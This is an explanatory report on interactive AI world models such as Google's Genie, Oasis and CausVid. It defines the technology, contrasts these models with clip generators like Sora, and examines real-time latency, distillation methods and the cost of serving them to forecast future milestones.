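# Forecasting real-time interactive world models: what the milestones are and why their dates are hard to predict

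## What an interactive world model is

An interactive world model is an AI system that generates an environment in real time while a person or another AI system acts inside it. A neural network produces each picture from the previous pictures and the user's latest action. The result looks like a video game, but nobody has modelled the terrain, placed the objects or written rules for how things move. Developers hope to use these systems for games and film, and for training robots and software agents in simulation, where mistakes do no damage.

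Project Genie, a browser prototype from Google, is an interactive world model that the public can try. The user first fills in two text boxes, one for the environment and one for the character. In Google's demonstration, according to T3's *Now Gemini AI lets you play God*, the first box described an alpine meadow with wildflowers, pine trees and a log cabin, and the second described a shiba inu, framed as in a third-person game. An image model then draws a still sketch of the scene, which the user can edit before the session begins. According to Google's *Get started with Project Genie*, the W, A, S and D keys move the character, the spacebar makes it jump and the arrow keys turn the camera, as in an ordinary computer game. When the user presses W, the dog walks up the meadow, onto ground that the model generates only after the key is pressed. When the session's time runs out, the user can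 run the same prompts again and may get a different meadow.

At first that timer stopped after 60 seconds. A November 2026 update raised the limit to three minutes for Genie 3, the older of the two models on offer, and let users type changes to the world while walking through it (Google, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026).

Three minutes is short for a game, and even shorter for teaching a robot to tidy a kitchen. Forecasting when interactive world models will be good enough for these jobs requires first breaking "good enough" into measurable parts and deciding which systems count.

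### The definition

Written as a formula, an interactive world model is a learned probability distribution over the next frame:

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

Here x is a frame, one still picture in the stream, and t is the present moment, so x₁ to xₜ are the frames the user has seen so far and xₜ₊₁ is the next one. An action, such as a key press, a camera move or a typed instruction, is written a, and aₜ is the latest. The bar means "given", and p assigns a probability to every picture that could come next. The distribution is "learned" because the network acquires it from training data, mostly video, instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. In the session above, the sketch is x₁, and the text prompt is another condition to the right of the bar.

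The model predicts a distribution over next frames, rather than a single frame, because the past rarely determines what comes next. Behind the log cabin there could be a stream or a woodpile, and either would fit the frames so far. The system has to pick one, so identical prompts can lead to different worlds. If the stream appears, it becomes part of the history, and a good model then gives high probability only to frames that keep it there.

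The actions make the model interactive. San Diego State University's lecture *AI World Models* gives a simple test: if the future stays the same when the action changes, the system is not a world model. In the formula, replacing aₜ with another action while holding everything else fixed must change the distribution. A clip generator such as OpenAI's Sora has no action input, since it takes a prompt and returns a finished video. The test is easy to pass, though, since even a model in which every key only nudged the camera would meet it.

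*From Masks to Worlds* (Bai, Lei et al., 2025) uses a much stricter definition. It reserves the phrase "true world model" for a system that combines a generator, a real-time loop of action and response, and a memory that keeps the world coherent over long stretches, and it treats that combination as a stage still to come. The looser definition is more useful for forecasting because it includes systems with poor memory and control, so forecasters can track both over the years instead of requiring them from the start.

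### How the next frame comes about

Generating each frame from the ones before it is called autoregressive generation. Chatbots write text the same way. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, Shlomi Fruchter, who co-leads Genie's development, compares a world model, which learns to predict what happens next given what an agent does, to a language model, which learns to predict the next word. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) points out two problems with this method. The history that the model must take into account grows with every frame, while the user expects a response many times a second. Small inaccuracies also accumulate, because the model builds each new frame on its own earlier output, including any errors in it.

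Interactive world models also have to handle a lot of data. A frame at 720p, the resolution of Genie 3, has 921,600 pixels with three colour values each, or about 2.8 million numbers. At 24 frames per second, that is about 66 million numbers every second, most of them redundant because parts of a picture, such as patches of sky, often look alike. Most systems therefore work on a latent representation, a much shorter list of numbers that keeps the important information in the picture. An encoder network compresses frames into this form, and a decoder network turns latent representations back into pixels.

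Diffusion is the most common way to generate the picture. During training, engineers add random noise to real frames, and the network learns to remove it. To generate a frame, the system starts from pure noise and removes it over several steps, guided by the history and the user's action. An interactive world model doesn't have to use diffusion. Bai and colleagues list Genie 1 and Mineworld, an open-source Minecraft-like system, among those that fill in masked pieces of an image instead.

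PAN, a model from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, shows the pieces working together. Its developers, the PAN Team (2025), in *PAN*, write the model as a product of three distributions, summed over the possible latent states s:

p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ) = Σ p(sₜ | oₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · p(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁)

Here o is an observation, the counterpart of x above. The equation's terms, from left to right, are an encoder that turns what is on screen into a latent state, a predictor that updates that state according to the user's action, and a diffusion decoder that generates video of the result. The predictor is an adapted language model, so the actions are ordinary sentences, and it outputs each new state as 256 tokens, each a list of numbers. For clarity, the equation includes only the latest observation, but the working system uses the full history of states and actions. What counts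 as the "next" observation can vary, and in PAN it is a short chunk of video for each instruction. A user steers PAN sentence by sentence and could not play a fast game in it.

### What it is not

A game engine, the software that runs an ordinary video game, stores the state of the world as exact values (the door is open, the player has twelve arrows), updates them by rules in code and draws the picture from them. A player who walks away from the open door and comes back finds it open because a value in memory still records it. An interactive world model stores no such values. According to Jacobs in *Google expands access to Project Genie*, it builds no continuous 3D geometry, and the user sees a stream of constantly regenerated frames. In Oasis, an imitation of Minecraft that the companies Decart and Etched released in 2024, Willison (2024) noticed that whenever he looked straight up at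 the sky or down at the ground, the model replaced the world he had been in with a new one. In a game engine, looking up only moves the camera. But an engine contains only what its programmers put there, so a player can't add a thunderstorm by typing a request if the programmers never built one.

Marble, the first product of Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, also turns a prompt into a place, and newspapers call it a world model too. It generates an explicit 3D scene. Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* describes its output as persistent, downloadable 3D worlds. Such a scene may consist of a mesh, which is a surface made of small triangles, or of Gaussian splats, which are soft coloured blobs positioned in space. The learned model runs once to generate the scene, and conventional software then draws the view from wherever the visitor stands.

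People who compare the two approaches usually have a stake in one of them. Parker-Holder and Fruchter, who build Genie, call frame-by-frame worlds far more dynamic and rich than those that depend on stored geometry. Campbell and Lai (2025), who write for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in World Labs, argue in *AI Learned to Talk. Now it's Learning to Build Reality* that stored geometry guarantees spatial coherence, which video-based models struggle to maintain. Both claims are plausible, and they hardly conflict, because one is about how much a world can change and the other is about how consistent it stays. Campbell and Lai also mention that video for training is abundant and good 3D data is scarce. This may matter more to a forecaster, because it gives the frame-by-frame approach more to learn from. The distinction between the approaches may not last, either. In September 2026 World Labs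 released Atlas, a model that, by the company's account in ITPro's *AMD to acquire another AI software firm, World Labs* (2026), works natively on text, images, video and 3D.

The name "world model" also covers systems that produce nothing to look at. Dreamer, a line of agents that Hafner and colleagues began in 2019, learns how to behave by rehearsing inside its own latent predictions, with no need to draw a picture of them. Yann LeCun's proposal, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture or JEPA, goes further and drops the decoder. In the version with actions, training minimises the distance

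‖ f(h(oₜ), aₜ) − h(oₜ₊₁) ‖

where h is the encoder and f the predictor. The model has to get the features of the next observation right and may ignore the pixels. The attraction is that a robot reaching for a cup has no use for the exact texture of the tablecloth. The PAN Team object that a network can cheat at this objective by mapping every observation to the same constant, which makes the distance zero and the model worthless. JEPA's developers add further terms to the training to prevent such a collapse. The PAN Team reply that these complicate training and still leave the predictions untethered from anything observable, but they are arguing for a rival design.

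This dispute is about how machines should plan, and resolving it would not tell us when people will be able to walk around in generated worlds. So when a "world model" such as Meta's V-JEPA 2 guides a robot arm, that is weak evidence about the dates this report considers.

### Two borderline cases

Many ordinary games now use AI upscaling, in which the engine draws each frame at low resolution and a neural network enlarges it. Some products also insert extra frames between those the engine drew. Such a game is not an interactive world model, even though a network may have produced most of the pixels on the screen and the picture changes when the player presses a key.

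An upscaler isn't an interactive world model, because the game engine still determines everything that happens. The upscaler's distribution is p(sharp frame | coarse frame), so the player's action affects it only through a picture the engine has already drawn. Without the engine, there is no next frame. Fruchter, by contrast, describes Genie as simulating the environment with no game engine running in the background. The distinction matters for forecasts about "AI-rendered" games, because upscaling could satisfy such a forecast on the day it is written.

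A walk through a generated but static scene is harder to classify. If someone makes a castle with Marble and walks around it, the castle falls outside the definition, because the learned model finished generating it before the walk began and nothing the visitor does can alter it. It still passes the lecture's test, taken literally, because the arrow keys change the view. A different model could generate every frame of an equally motionless castle from the earlier frames and the camera's movements, and for half a minute the two could look identical. This second model meets the definition, though with a very small set of actions.

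*Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) makes the same distinction between "static 3D snapshots" and Genie 3, which generates the path ahead as the user moves. Whether a system is an interactive world model depends on how it generates the next frame, which a demonstration video seldom shows.

### Where the idea came from

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber popularised the term with their 2018 paper "World Models". They trained one network to compress the frames of a simple game into short lists of numbers, and a second to predict the next list from the current one and the player's action. A small controller chose the actions. In a level based on the shooter Doom, the controller practised entirely inside the second network's predictions, and the skill carried over to the actual game.

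Two years later, Kim and colleagues at Nvidia set out to reproduce the game itself rather than train agents. Their GameGAN learned Pac-Man from recordings of play and the matching key presses, without access to the game's code. (A GAN, or generative adversarial network, trains a generator against a second network trained to distinguish the generator's output from real data.) GameGAN showed that next-frame prediction could produce a copy of a game that a person could play, though only a simple two-dimensional game that already existed. Genie and its competitors differ mainly in breadth, since they start from a prompt rather than a particular game.

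### Five properties to watch

Progress since then has come along five lines, and existing systems have shown a characteristic failure on each:

- Speed is the number of frames generated per second and the delay before an action shows; Google lists slow controls among Project Genie's known issues.
- Control is the range of things a user can do and how reliably the world obeys, which it fails to do when a Project Genie character runs backwards.
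- Duration is how long a session can last before it stops or visibly decays, as when a stream grows darker over time.
- Memory is how far back the model can recall what has left the view, and Oasis lost it at a glance upwards.
- Accuracy is how well the world matches the physics and places it depicts; Genie 3 at its launch could not reproduce real locations with perfect geographic accuracy.

These properties need not improve together. When Google released Genie 4 to subscribers, it advertised better visuals, better physics and live sound, but kept Genie 3 available for people who wanted longer runs.

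## Why a good video clip is not yet a world

Ten seconds of video from a clip generator can look identical to ten seconds from an interactive world model. But a clip generator can keep revising every frame until the whole clip is ready, while an interactive world model has to finish each frame before the user has chosen the next action and can't change it afterward. People often infer from the rapid improvement of clips that playable worlds must be close. Whether they are right depends on how much this difference matters.

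### All frames together, or one at a time

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the technical report on the first Sora, describes a clip generator that works on a latent representation of video. The representation is cut into "spacetime patches", small blocks that each cover part of the picture for a short stretch of time. To make a video, Sora starts with a grid of patches filled with random noise, and the grid's size sets the video's length and shape. A diffusion transformer then removes the noise from all the patches together. Every patch can influence every other, so the end of the clip can affect its beginning.

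OpenAI demonstrated this by extending videos backward. It took a segment of generated video and had Sora produce three different openings that all lead to it. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, a clip generator Google released in November 2026, can likewise fill in the video between a given key frame and last frame, according to Infobae's *Qué ofrece Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash para la creación de clips* (2026).

Written as a formula, a clip generator draws a whole video from the distribution

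p(x₁, …, x_T | c)

where c is the prompt and x_T the last frame. The rules of probability let anyone rewrite this as a chain of next-frame predictions, p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) and so on, so a flawless frame-by-frame model could produce exactly the same clips. Real models make mistakes, and joint generation gives them a chance to repair an early frame that doesn't fit a later one. Because errors build up without that chance, Parker-Holder and Fruchter consider frame-by-frame generation the harder technical problem of the two.

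In live use, a world model must also show each frame before the user has made any later key presses, a difficulty that even a flawless model could not escape. If a clip generator were built to accept a list of every key press in advance, its first frame could depend on the last key press.

### Ten seconds in the meadow

Suppose someone asks a clip generator for ten seconds of a shiba inu running up a meadow and jumping onto the porch of a log cabin. At 24 frames per second, the clip has 240 frames. Halfway through denoising, the last frames show a blurred dog on a blurred porch, but the cabin in the opening frames has no porch. The model can still add one, or move the cabin closer so that the dog arrives in time. It can change any frame until the final step, and if the result is bad, the user can discard it and generate another.

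Now suppose a user steers the dog through the same meadow with a keyboard. The first frame shows the user a cabin without a porch, so when the dog reaches the front door four seconds later, the model can't add one without visibly altering the building. It can still invent anything that hasn't been on screen, such as the back wall. At second six the user turns the dog around and heads for the trees, and the model has to produce them at once. If it gives the dog a fifth leg in frame 150, that leg becomes part of the history it uses to generate frame 151. The model can revise only the frame it is working on, and it has about 42 milliseconds for each one to keep up with the frame rate.

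An interactive model also has to produce a good video for any sequence of actions the user chooses, whereas a clip generator has to produce only one good video. If the user chooses among four directions every second, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences in ten seconds.

Clips also look better because their makers can choose the best of many attempts. Chinese users call these repeated attempts "drawing cards", and DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a November 2026 test of four clip generators, complains that a handful of test videos cost 100 yuan. Viewers can't tell how many attempts a demonstration clip took, whereas someone walking through a generated world always sees the first attempt.

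A clip generator can be partly interactive. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 produces clips of up to 30 seconds that users can extend several times (Kobsik, 2026, *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generates 30-second video clips with built-in audio*). A user could treat this as a very slow interactive world by watching half a minute, typing what should happen next, and waiting for the next half minute. But each extension has to continue from an ending that the model can no longer change, so the problem of commitment remains, though it arises less often. Five minutes of video made this way contain nine such joins, compared with about 7,200 for frame-by-frame generation at 24 frames per second.

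### What OpenAI claimed for Sora

In its February 2024 report on Sora, OpenAI claimed that training ever larger video models was "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". As evidence, it cited behaviours that nobody had programmed. Scenes kept their three-dimensional shape as the camera moved, people and animals often persisted while hidden from view, and a painter's strokes stayed on the canvas. When the prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora produced footage of the game with a player moving through it.

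The Minecraft footage comes closest to an interactive world, but Sora generated the player's moves along with the scenery, so it never had to respond to a move from outside. The rest of the evidence is sample videos that OpenAI picked, without measurements. OpenAI also reported that glass didn't shatter properly, eating didn't always change the food, objects appeared from nowhere and long samples lost coherence. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, an early review, found another failure in a video of two pirate ships fighting inside a cup. The rim of the cup slipped out of the frame as the camera moved, then rose out of the waves. The review questioned whether Sora had learned a world model at all, meaning a model that predicts the future state of an environment, perhaps given actions within it.

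OpenAI gave up Sora as a product but kept the aim of simulating the world. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) compared the 2024 model to GPT-1, the earliest ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, and said the team had worked on world simulation ever since. Six months later OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, and the product went offline on April 26, 2026. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the closure to excessive use of compute. *Is The AI Bubble Bursting?* (Rahul M, 2026) also points to compute costs, and adds that the research team would continue with world simulation, now for robotics. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported that the company may bring Sora back.

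The closure is weak evidence about whether the 2024 claim was right, because a company can stop selling clips that cost too much to make, regardless of what the underlying model has learned. It does show that clips were expensive to make even without a deadline for each frame.

### Clip generators in late 2026

Video clips kept improving without Sora. DoNews reports that Omni 1.2 Flash reached first place on both relevant leaderboards at Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. According to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026), the model generates 3 to 15 seconds of 720p video at $0.07 per second, so a full-length clip costs about a dollar. Users can then enlarge the best takes to 1080p or 4K. Google concedes that the model still struggles with fast sports, rapid script changes and complex physics. Two Chinese competitors, Seedance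 2.5 and Vidu Q4 Preview, can generate clips of up to 30 and 16 seconds, respectively.

None of these lengths is a record. In its 2024 report, OpenAI advertised clips of up to a minute, though as a laboratory result. Around the time of Genie 3's launch, R&D World reported that consumers could get clips of roughly 20 seconds from Sora. Since then, developers have improved the sound, the price and the consistency of faces and products within a clip. Clip lengths show no clear trend that could be used to forecast how long worlds will last.

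Published generation times for the current models are hard to find. Coverage of Omni's launch gives the price per second of video instead. Even fast generation would not be enough for a live world. A generator that made a 15-second clip in five seconds would be three times as fast as playback, but the user would wait five seconds for the first frame and could not change anything in the clip by pressing keys after generation started.

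### DeepMind's comparison

When Google DeepMind launched Genie 3 in August 2025, it published a table comparing the model with three earlier Google systems, GameNGen (a research project that reproduced the shooter Doom), Genie 2 and Veo (Google's clip generator at the time). The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds* lists the five points of comparison as resolution, domain, control, interaction horizon and latency. The table below covers all but the interaction horizon and draws largely on PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025) and TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025).

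| System | Resolution | Domain | Control | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameNGen | Low | Doom only | The game's own controls | Real time |
| Genie 2 | 360p | 3D environments | A small set of actions | Not real time |
| Veo | Up to 4K | General | Instructions for the whole video | No live input |
| Genie 3 | 720p | General | Movement and typed events | Real time |

Resolution is the number of pixels in a frame. A 720p frame has four times as many pixels as a 360p frame, and a 4K frame has nine times as many as a 720p frame. The clip generator has much higher resolution, but a sharp picture can still show the wrong thing.

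Domain is the range of worlds a system can generate. GameNGen ran in real time before Genie 3 did, but only for one old game. A forecast of "real-time generation" alone would therefore have come true early, with GameNGen, which few people would call a general world model.

Control depends on when the user can influence the video as much as on what they can influence. DoNews gave the four clip generators it tested a prompt listing nine dance moves in order. Seedance 2.5 and Wan 3.0 generated nearly all of them, and Kling 4.0 left one out. This control is impressive, but the user had to specify every move before generation began.

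Latency is the delay between an action and the first frame that shows its effect. For Genie, this includes the time a key press takes to reach Google's chips over the network and the time the finished frame takes to return, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*. DeepMind's table records only whether a system runs in real time, which for Genie 2 depends on the version. According to Kowatek's *Google’s Genie 2 “world model” reveal leaves more questions than answers*, Google said that its published samples came from a slow base model and that a distilled version, a faster model trained to imitate the slow one, could run in real time at reduced quality.

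The interaction horizon, which is how long a user can keep interacting, needs the most caution. PetaPixel gives 10 to 20 seconds for Genie 2 and multiple minutes for Genie 3. TechRadar's *Watch this* gives a limit of 8 seconds for Veo 3, but that is the length of a clip, which nobody can interact with. Putting these figures in one column would wrongly suggest that Veo 3 generates a short-lived world and that longer clips would make it last. It would also rank Seedance 2.5, with its 30-second clips, above Genie 2.

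The figure of "multiple minutes" also comes from the developer. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*, the product page for Genie 3, claims sustained interaction "without degrading". When Starling Lab (2026) tried the model on a scene from the 1930s Dust Bowl, textures softened and shapes grew vague after about thirty seconds. This is a reason to treat the figure as an upper estimate, though one test of one scene doesn't refute the claim.

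### From better clips to playable worlds

The common inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Clip generators are improving fast.
2. Most of what makes a good clip also makes a good interactive world.
3. Whatever is missing will be quick to add.
4. Therefore playable worlds are close.

Clips are indeed improving fast in appearance, sound and price, if not in length, so the argument turns on the other two premises.

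Appearance and motion do carry over from clips to worlds. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* credits Gemini Omni, the family of clip generators described above, with anchoring its simulations "in real-world appearance and behavior". At Google's developer conference in 2026, heise online still listed moving people, ambient sound and 4K resolution among the things Genie could not do. By the end of October, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, Genie 4 had people whom users could steer and sound generated in real time. Google's clips had sound by August 2025, more than a year before its worlds did.

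Training data carries over as well, since both kinds of model learn mostly from video, although ordinary footage includes no record of key presses. Pretrained weights, the numbers a network has learned, can also carry over, because engineers can convert a finished clip generator into a fast frame-by-frame model instead of starting from nothing. Google says Genie 4 "builds on" the Gemini models, which may or may not mean that Google converted a clip generator in this way. OpenAI expects some transfer too. PocketGamer.biz's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video-generation app less than two years after launch* reports that the company will apply its video techniques to training robots, though a plan is weaker evidence than a working system such as Genie 4.

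Skill at generating clips helps much less with responding to unforeseen actions. Google DeepMind says that details in Genie 4 drift more noticeably as a simulation runs longer, after several complex prompt edits, or when the user moves around the scene. None of these conditions arise in an ordinary clip, because it is short and its prompt is complete before generation starts. A model can therefore become excellent at generating clips without ever having to handle them.

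Stability shows the same pattern. Parker-Holder and Fruchter listed five limitations of Genie 3 in August 2025, and four of them reappear on the Genie 4 page almost fifteen months later, including a session length of "a few minutes". Google's clip generators improved a great deal over the same period. However, the Indian Express reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor.

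Better clips may even lead to slower interactive models. A clip generator doesn't have to produce frames in real time, so its developers can use more computation on every frame. An interactive model that inherits the better picture may also need the extra computation. Veo 3 offered 4K in 2025, when Genie 3 ran at 720p.

So the third premise is the weak one, but the conclusion could still be true. The first Genie generated about one frame per second in 2024, and Genie 3 generated 24 per second in August 2025. Anyone who watched Sora's debut and predicted real-time worlds within two years was right, although those worlds did not last for hours. This year's clips are a fair guide to how next year's worlds will look and sound, but a forecast of how long they will last should start from the record of interactive models.

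## What real time requires and what it costs

Speed, the first of the five properties, combines frame rate and latency. Developers usually advertise the frame rate, but a system with a high frame rate can still respond too slowly to be playable.

### Smooth pictures, late responses

*FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, gives the example of a model that generates 30 frames as a single batch in one second. The model reaches 30 frames per second, but the user waits a full second to see the effect of a key press. The paper therefore counts responses per second, which is 1,000 divided by the latency in milliseconds, so the model in the example scores 1. The paper's target is a latency of at most 50 milliseconds, or 20 responses per second, because studies of human-computer interaction have found that people start to notice delays of about 50 to 60 milliseconds.

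A model can also respond quickly but have a low frame rate. One that generates a single frame at a time and takes 50 milliseconds for each would meet the Apple target, but it could not exceed 20 frames per second. *MoWorld* (2026) sets the minimum for real time at 30 frames per second, citing a computer graphics textbook. *World-T3* (2026) treats 16 as real time, and Microsoft has used the phrase for a model that generates just over 10. A forecast that says only "real time" therefore leaves the required frame rate uncertain by about a factor of three, and it doesn't specify latency at all.

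Publicity for Oasis, the Minecraft imitation from 2024, confused frame rate with latency. The Decoder reported that Oasis generated 20 frames per second with "zero latency", a new frame every 0.04 seconds. Twenty frames per second would mean one every 0.05 seconds, and either figure measures the interval between frames, not how long a key press takes to show on screen.

### The time budget

A real-time model has about 42 milliseconds for each frame at 24 frames per second, 33 milliseconds at 30 frames per second, and 17 at 60.

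Network delay adds to latency but doesn't use up this budget, because one frame can travel to the user while the GPU, the chip that runs the model, works on the next. Suppose a model takes 42 milliseconds per frame and the user lives 10,000 kilometres from the data centre. Light in optical fibre travels roughly 200,000 kilometres per second, so the key press and the returning frame need at least 100 milliseconds for the round trip. The user sees a smooth 24 frames per second, but each action takes at least 142 milliseconds to show. Speeding the model up to 60 frames per second would cut that delay by only about 25 milliseconds.

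Reactor, a company that hosts interactive video models for other developers, wants latency below 100 milliseconds worldwide. In *The Next Medium*, a talk on behalf of the company, Ahres (2026) concludes that users in India or Japan need a GPU in their own country or as close as possible. Ahres gives no measurements of how often Reactor meets this latency target.

### Why blocks of frames delay the response

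Many models generate several frames at once, in a block or "chunk". This raises the frame rate because a GPU performs thousands of calculations in parallel, and generating a single frame may not use its full capacity. Chou and colleagues ran into this problem when they generated video in the smallest possible units. Larger blocks also make training easier, because the frames within a block can influence one another, as they do in a clip generator.

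The drawback of generating frames in blocks, as *WorldCam* (2026) points out, is that the model needs the user's actions for every frame in a block before it starts. Of the systems the paper examines, Yume generates 32 frames per block and GameCraft generates 33. At 24 frames per second, 33 frames last about 1.4 seconds. If a user presses "jump" just after the model has started on a block, the jump can't appear until the next block.

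Short blocks cause the same problem on a smaller scale. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes a browser game that runs on a single B200, a recent Nvidia data-centre GPU. Each step takes about 70 milliseconds and produces two frames, which is 35 milliseconds per frame, within the 50 that a 20-frame-per-second stream allows. But a user waits at least 70 milliseconds for a response, plus the network delay. The frames also pass through a short queue that spaces them evenly, which can add a little more delay.

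*Block Cascading* (2025) generates several blocks in parallel by starting on future blocks before the current one is finished. Chou and colleagues note that this improves throughput but doesn't reduce the latency of each frame.

### CausVid: from 219 seconds to 1.3

*From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024) showed how to turn a slow clip generator into a fast autoregressive model. The original generator took 219 seconds to produce a ten-second video at 640×352 pixels on one H100, the Nvidia GPU that preceded the B200. The converted model, CausVid, produced its first frames after 1.3 seconds, then generated 9.4 frames per second on the same hardware. Its speed came from three methods that most later systems also use.

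The first is compression into a latent representation, with five latent frames for every 16 frames of video. This greatly reduces computation because a diffusion model uses attention, which compares each part of the video with the other parts, and the computation attention requires grows with the square of the number of parts.

Next, Yin and colleagues cut the number of denoising steps from 50 to 4. Every step is a full pass through the network, so the time falls almost in proportion. (For a sense of scale, Chou and colleagues measured 41.6 milliseconds per pass for a model with 1.3 billion parameters on a B200. Fifty passes would take 2.1 seconds, and four take 166 milliseconds.) Simply skipping steps would ruin the picture, so the fast model has to learn from the slow one by distillation. CausVid's version, distribution matching distillation, changes the student's weights φ according to

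∇KL ≈ −E[ (s_data − s_gen) · dG/dφ ]

Here G is the student's output, and KL measures how far the student's distribution of videos is from the teacher's. Each s is a score, the direction of change that would make a noisy video more probable. The teacher supplies s_data, and a second network, which keeps training on the student's latest videos, supplies s_gen. The difference between the two scores pushes the student toward videos that are likely under the teacher and away from those the student produces too often. The student has to match the teacher's outputs but not the steps that produce them, so the two can have different architectures.

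CausVid depends on that freedom, because its teacher sees the whole clip and its student sees only the past. The student uses causal attention, which follows the rule

M(i, j) = 1 if ⌊j/k⌋ ≤ ⌊i/k⌋, and 0 otherwise

M(i, j) is 1 when frame i may use information from frame j, k is the number of latent frames per block, and the brackets round down. A frame can therefore use information only from its own block and earlier ones. With this causal attention, the results for old frames stay valid when a new block is added. The model stores them in a "KV cache", named after the keys and values that attention uses, and computes only the new block. A clip generator can't reuse results this way, because adding a frame changes what the network computes for all the others.

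Latency fell by a factor of almost 170, while throughput rose by a factor of about 16. Latency improved more because users of the old model had to wait for the entire clip before seeing any of it. CausVid still generated frames more slowly than the 12 per second of its training videos, so it fell short of real time by that standard. Its decoder also could not produce any pixels until all five latent frames in a block were complete. Yin and colleagues estimated that decoding frame by frame could reduce latency by another factor of ten.

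Distillation also reduced quality. CausVid's videos flickered more and varied less than the teacher's. But the conversion took only about two days on 64 H100s, which helps explain why so many laboratories have been able to build on the approach.

### WHAMM: a whole picture in a few passes

Microsoft took another route to a similar speed. Its earlier model, WHAM, generated each picture one token at a time, as a chatbot generates text. Each picture required 540 tokens, and WHAM produced about one picture per second. At ten pictures per second, this method would need to make more than 5,000 predictions per second in sequence.

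Microsoft Research's *WHAMM! Real-time world modelling of interactive environments* describes how its successor predicts the tokens in parallel. An encoder represents each 640×360 frame of the shooter Quake II as 576 tokens. To generate the next frame, the model works as follows:

1. A "backbone" network with about 500 million parameters reads the nine previous frames and the player's actions, and guesses all 576 tokens at once.
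2. The system masks some of those tokens, which means that it hides them.
3. A "refinement" network half the size predicts the hidden tokens again, using the remaining ones and a summary from the backbone.
4. The system repeats the masking and refinement a few times, and then a decoder turns the tokens into a picture.

The backbone is slow, so it runs only once per frame. The refinement network can run several times because it is smaller and reads much less input. WHAMM generates more than 10 frames per second this way, although Microsoft didn't name the hardware. Its frames are almost the same size as CausVid's, but it covers only part of one level of one game, while CausVid makes video of anything a user describes. WHAMM responds to a keyboard or controller, and CausVid users can change the prompt while the model runs.

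When Microsoft opened WHAMM to the public, it found that serving so many people "introduced noticeable latency into the actions". The frame rate measured in a laboratory did not show how responsive the model would feel to users.

### The fastest systems of 2026

Once distillation had removed most denoising steps, other parts of the process took up most of the time. Chou and colleagues timed Causal Forcing++, the fastest comparable model they could find, on one B200. It needed 272 milliseconds to generate four frames at 832×480. The two denoising steps took 83 milliseconds, the cache update 42, and the decoder 147. *ABot-World-0* (2026), which describes a model for desktop computers, reports that the bottleneck similarly shifted toward decoding, attention and memory.

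Apple's FastFrames replaced the decoder with a simpler network that takes 1 millisecond and the cache update with one that takes 2 milliseconds. It also rearranged the calculations so that a denoising step took 16 milliseconds instead of 42. The total fell to 36 milliseconds, and the model's score on VBench, an automated benchmark of video quality, stayed level with that of Causal Forcing++.

The table compares FastFrames with other systems from 2026.

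| System | Reported speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| FastFrames, 1.3 billion parameters (Chou and colleagues) | 36 ms per response | One B200 |
| FastFrames, 14 billion parameters (Chou and colleagues) | 45 ms per response | Eight B200s |
| LingBot, 1.3 billion parameters, with Apple's changes (Chou and colleagues) | 52 ms per response | Eight B200s |
| *World-T3* | 20.6 frames per second | One B200 |
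| *MoWorld* | Up to 50 frames per second | Neural processing units |

The 36-millisecond figure needs two qualifications. First, it comes from a model that turns text into video, with no keyboard or camera control, and Chou and colleagues leave adding control without slowing the model down to future work. LingBot, which lets the user steer the camera, is a better guide to interactive use. Apple's changes cut LingBot's latency from 842 milliseconds to 52, but only with eight GPUs. Second, each FastFrames response is four frames long, or 167 milliseconds at 24 frames per second. A user who presses a key just after those frames start playing may have to wait for all four, unless the system discards the ones it hasn't shown yet.

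Some systems no longer need a data centre. ABot-World-0 and the model in *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) each run in real time on a single RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card. Matrix-Game 4.0's developers compared it with four other systems, and its latency was about a fifth of the next fastest system's. However, it starts from a crude version of each scene, made of flat-coloured blocks, and adds detail such as stone walls and palm trees. This makes it closer to the AI upscaling discussed earlier than to Genie, which also has to generate the layout.

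### What an hour of play costs

An ordinary game costs its publisher very little per hour of play because the player's own device renders the graphics, but a world model in a data centre needs expensive hardware for as long as someone is playing. According to TechPowerUp's *Etched Introduces AI-Powered Games Without GPUs, Displays Minecraft Replica*, Oasis needed eight H100s for five players, or 1.6 GPUs per player.

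The start-up Odyssey has published one of the few cost figures for a real-time world model. Its 2025 research preview streamed up to 30 frames per second from clusters of H100s and responded in as little as 40 milliseconds. Odyssey's *AI video you can both watch and interact with in real-time* put the infrastructure cost at $1 to $2 per user-hour, depending on video quality, and said it was "decreasing fast". Developers of later systems usually report a frame rate and a GPU model but no hourly cost, so there is no public series of costs to extrapolate.

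Odyssey's figure is still enough to estimate the cost of a free game. If a million players each played for an hour a day, the company would spend $1 million to $2 million per day, or $365 million to $730 million per year. Each of those players would cost it $30 to $60 per month, including those who never pay anything. If a tenth of the players were online at the busiest time and each needed one GPU, the company would also need 100,000 GPUs. At Oasis's ratio of 1.6 GPUs per player, it would need 160,000.

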